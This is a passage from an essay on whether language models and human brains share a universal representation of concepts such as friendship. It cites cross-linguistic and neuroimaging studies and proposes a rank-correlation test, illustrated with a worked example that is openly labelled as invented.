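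Brain data show a similar gap between individuals and the group. Durstewitz and Buehler cite a 2025 study of brain scans in which patterns specific to one person explained over 30 per cent of the variation in that person's responses but less than 2 per cent in other people's. Social concepts accounted for a disproportionate share of the differences. A model's representation of friendship could therefore match the average of many brains but match each one poorly. The match between vision models and macaque neurons described earlier does not address this possibility, because it concerns photographs of objects.

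Languages differ as well. Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings*, compared the semantic neighbourhoods of 1,010 meanings in 41 languages. Meanings agreed best in domains with a lot of internal structure, namely number, quantity and kinship, which include the two easy cases in models. An abstract concept such as the number seven, which nobody can point at, can evidently recur across languages if its relations to other concepts are strict enough.

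Lewis et al. (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, found, though, that abstract meanings vary more between languages on average than concrete ones. They used models trained on Wikipedia articles in 35 languages and on English essays by speakers of those languages. The relations between meanings also varied less within a domain than between domains. If this holds for social relationships, the position of friendship relative to kinship and rivalry should differ less between languages than its position relative to trade or religion. Both concrete and abstract meanings differed more between languages whose speakers were farther apart in geography, environment or culture.

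#### What universality could mean where people differ

One answer is that a universal concept contains only what everyone accepts. For friendship, this might be little more than liking someone. This definition would be easy to find in every model, but it would not distinguish friendship from related concepts, because it would also cover many relatives and colleagues.

The definition could also describe people's disagreement about which cases a concept covers. Suppose half of all people say that a colleague they like but never see outside work is a friend. A good definition would then put such colleagues near the edge of the region for friendship in every model, and a lifelong confidant well inside it. This requires more than agreement on a single average vector, because models would have to agree on which cases are doubtful.

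Models could also agree with each other without matching any person's concept. A language model learns from millions of writers, so two models could arrive at the same mixture of those writers' concepts even if hardly any writer has that mixture in mind. The definition would then be model-independent, as the original question requires, but it would describe a body of writing and not a concept that people share. Training models on writings from separate societies, as suggested earlier, would help distinguish these possibilities.

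### A test for friendship

None of the studies of models described here reports a result for friendship. Hu and colleagues compared the point clouds of 40 words, including "belief", "hope" and "welfare", but none of the words names a personal relationship. In the work on moving concept vectors between models, the closest concepts were emotions and fairness. The following results are therefore invented.

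Suppose two models each rank five anchors by how close they are to friendship. This simplifies the anchor profiles described earlier by keeping only the order of the anchors.

| Anchor | Rank in first model | Rank in second model | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Loyalty | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Kinship | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Trade | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Rivalry | 5 | 4 | 1 |

With $n$ anchors and differences $d$ between the ranks, the rank correlation is

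$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6\times 4}{5\times 24} = 0.8.$$

With five anchors, a second model that ordered them at random would score 0.8 or more in about 7 per cent of cases. Five anchors have only 120 possible orders, and 8 of them match the first model's order at least this well: the same order, four that differ from it by one swap of adjacent anchors, and three that differ by two separate swaps of this kind. With ten anchors, fewer than one random order in 200 would score 0.8 or more.

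More anchors would not be enough, because a better match than a random order would give is too easy to get. Any model that has learned English will probably place trust closer than trade to both friendship and companionship. If the anchors in the second model, ordered by closeness to companionship, are trust, loyalty, kinship, trade and rivalry, then companionship matches the first model's friendship perfectly, and better than the second model's own friendship does. A test should therefore compare friendship's profile in the first model with the profiles of perhaps a hundred related concepts in the second, and check whether friendship is the closest match, which would happen by chance one time in a hundred.

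The researchers would have to choose the anchors before seeing results and include some, such as equality, obligation and choice, that distinguish friendship from related concepts. Because a concept's representation changes with context, they would need many passages about friendship instead of one prompt. They could split the passages in half and compare the two profiles within a single model. If the two profiles agree at only 0.85, a score of 0.8 between models is nearly as high as it can be. Null calibration would show how much of the score could arise by chance.

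The models should differ in architecture, objective and training text. Speakers of different languages should rank the same anchors, to show how much they agree with one another and whether the models match some groups better than others. Finally, a map fitted on unrelated concepts should translate one model's vector for friendship into a vector that makes another model write specifically about friends.
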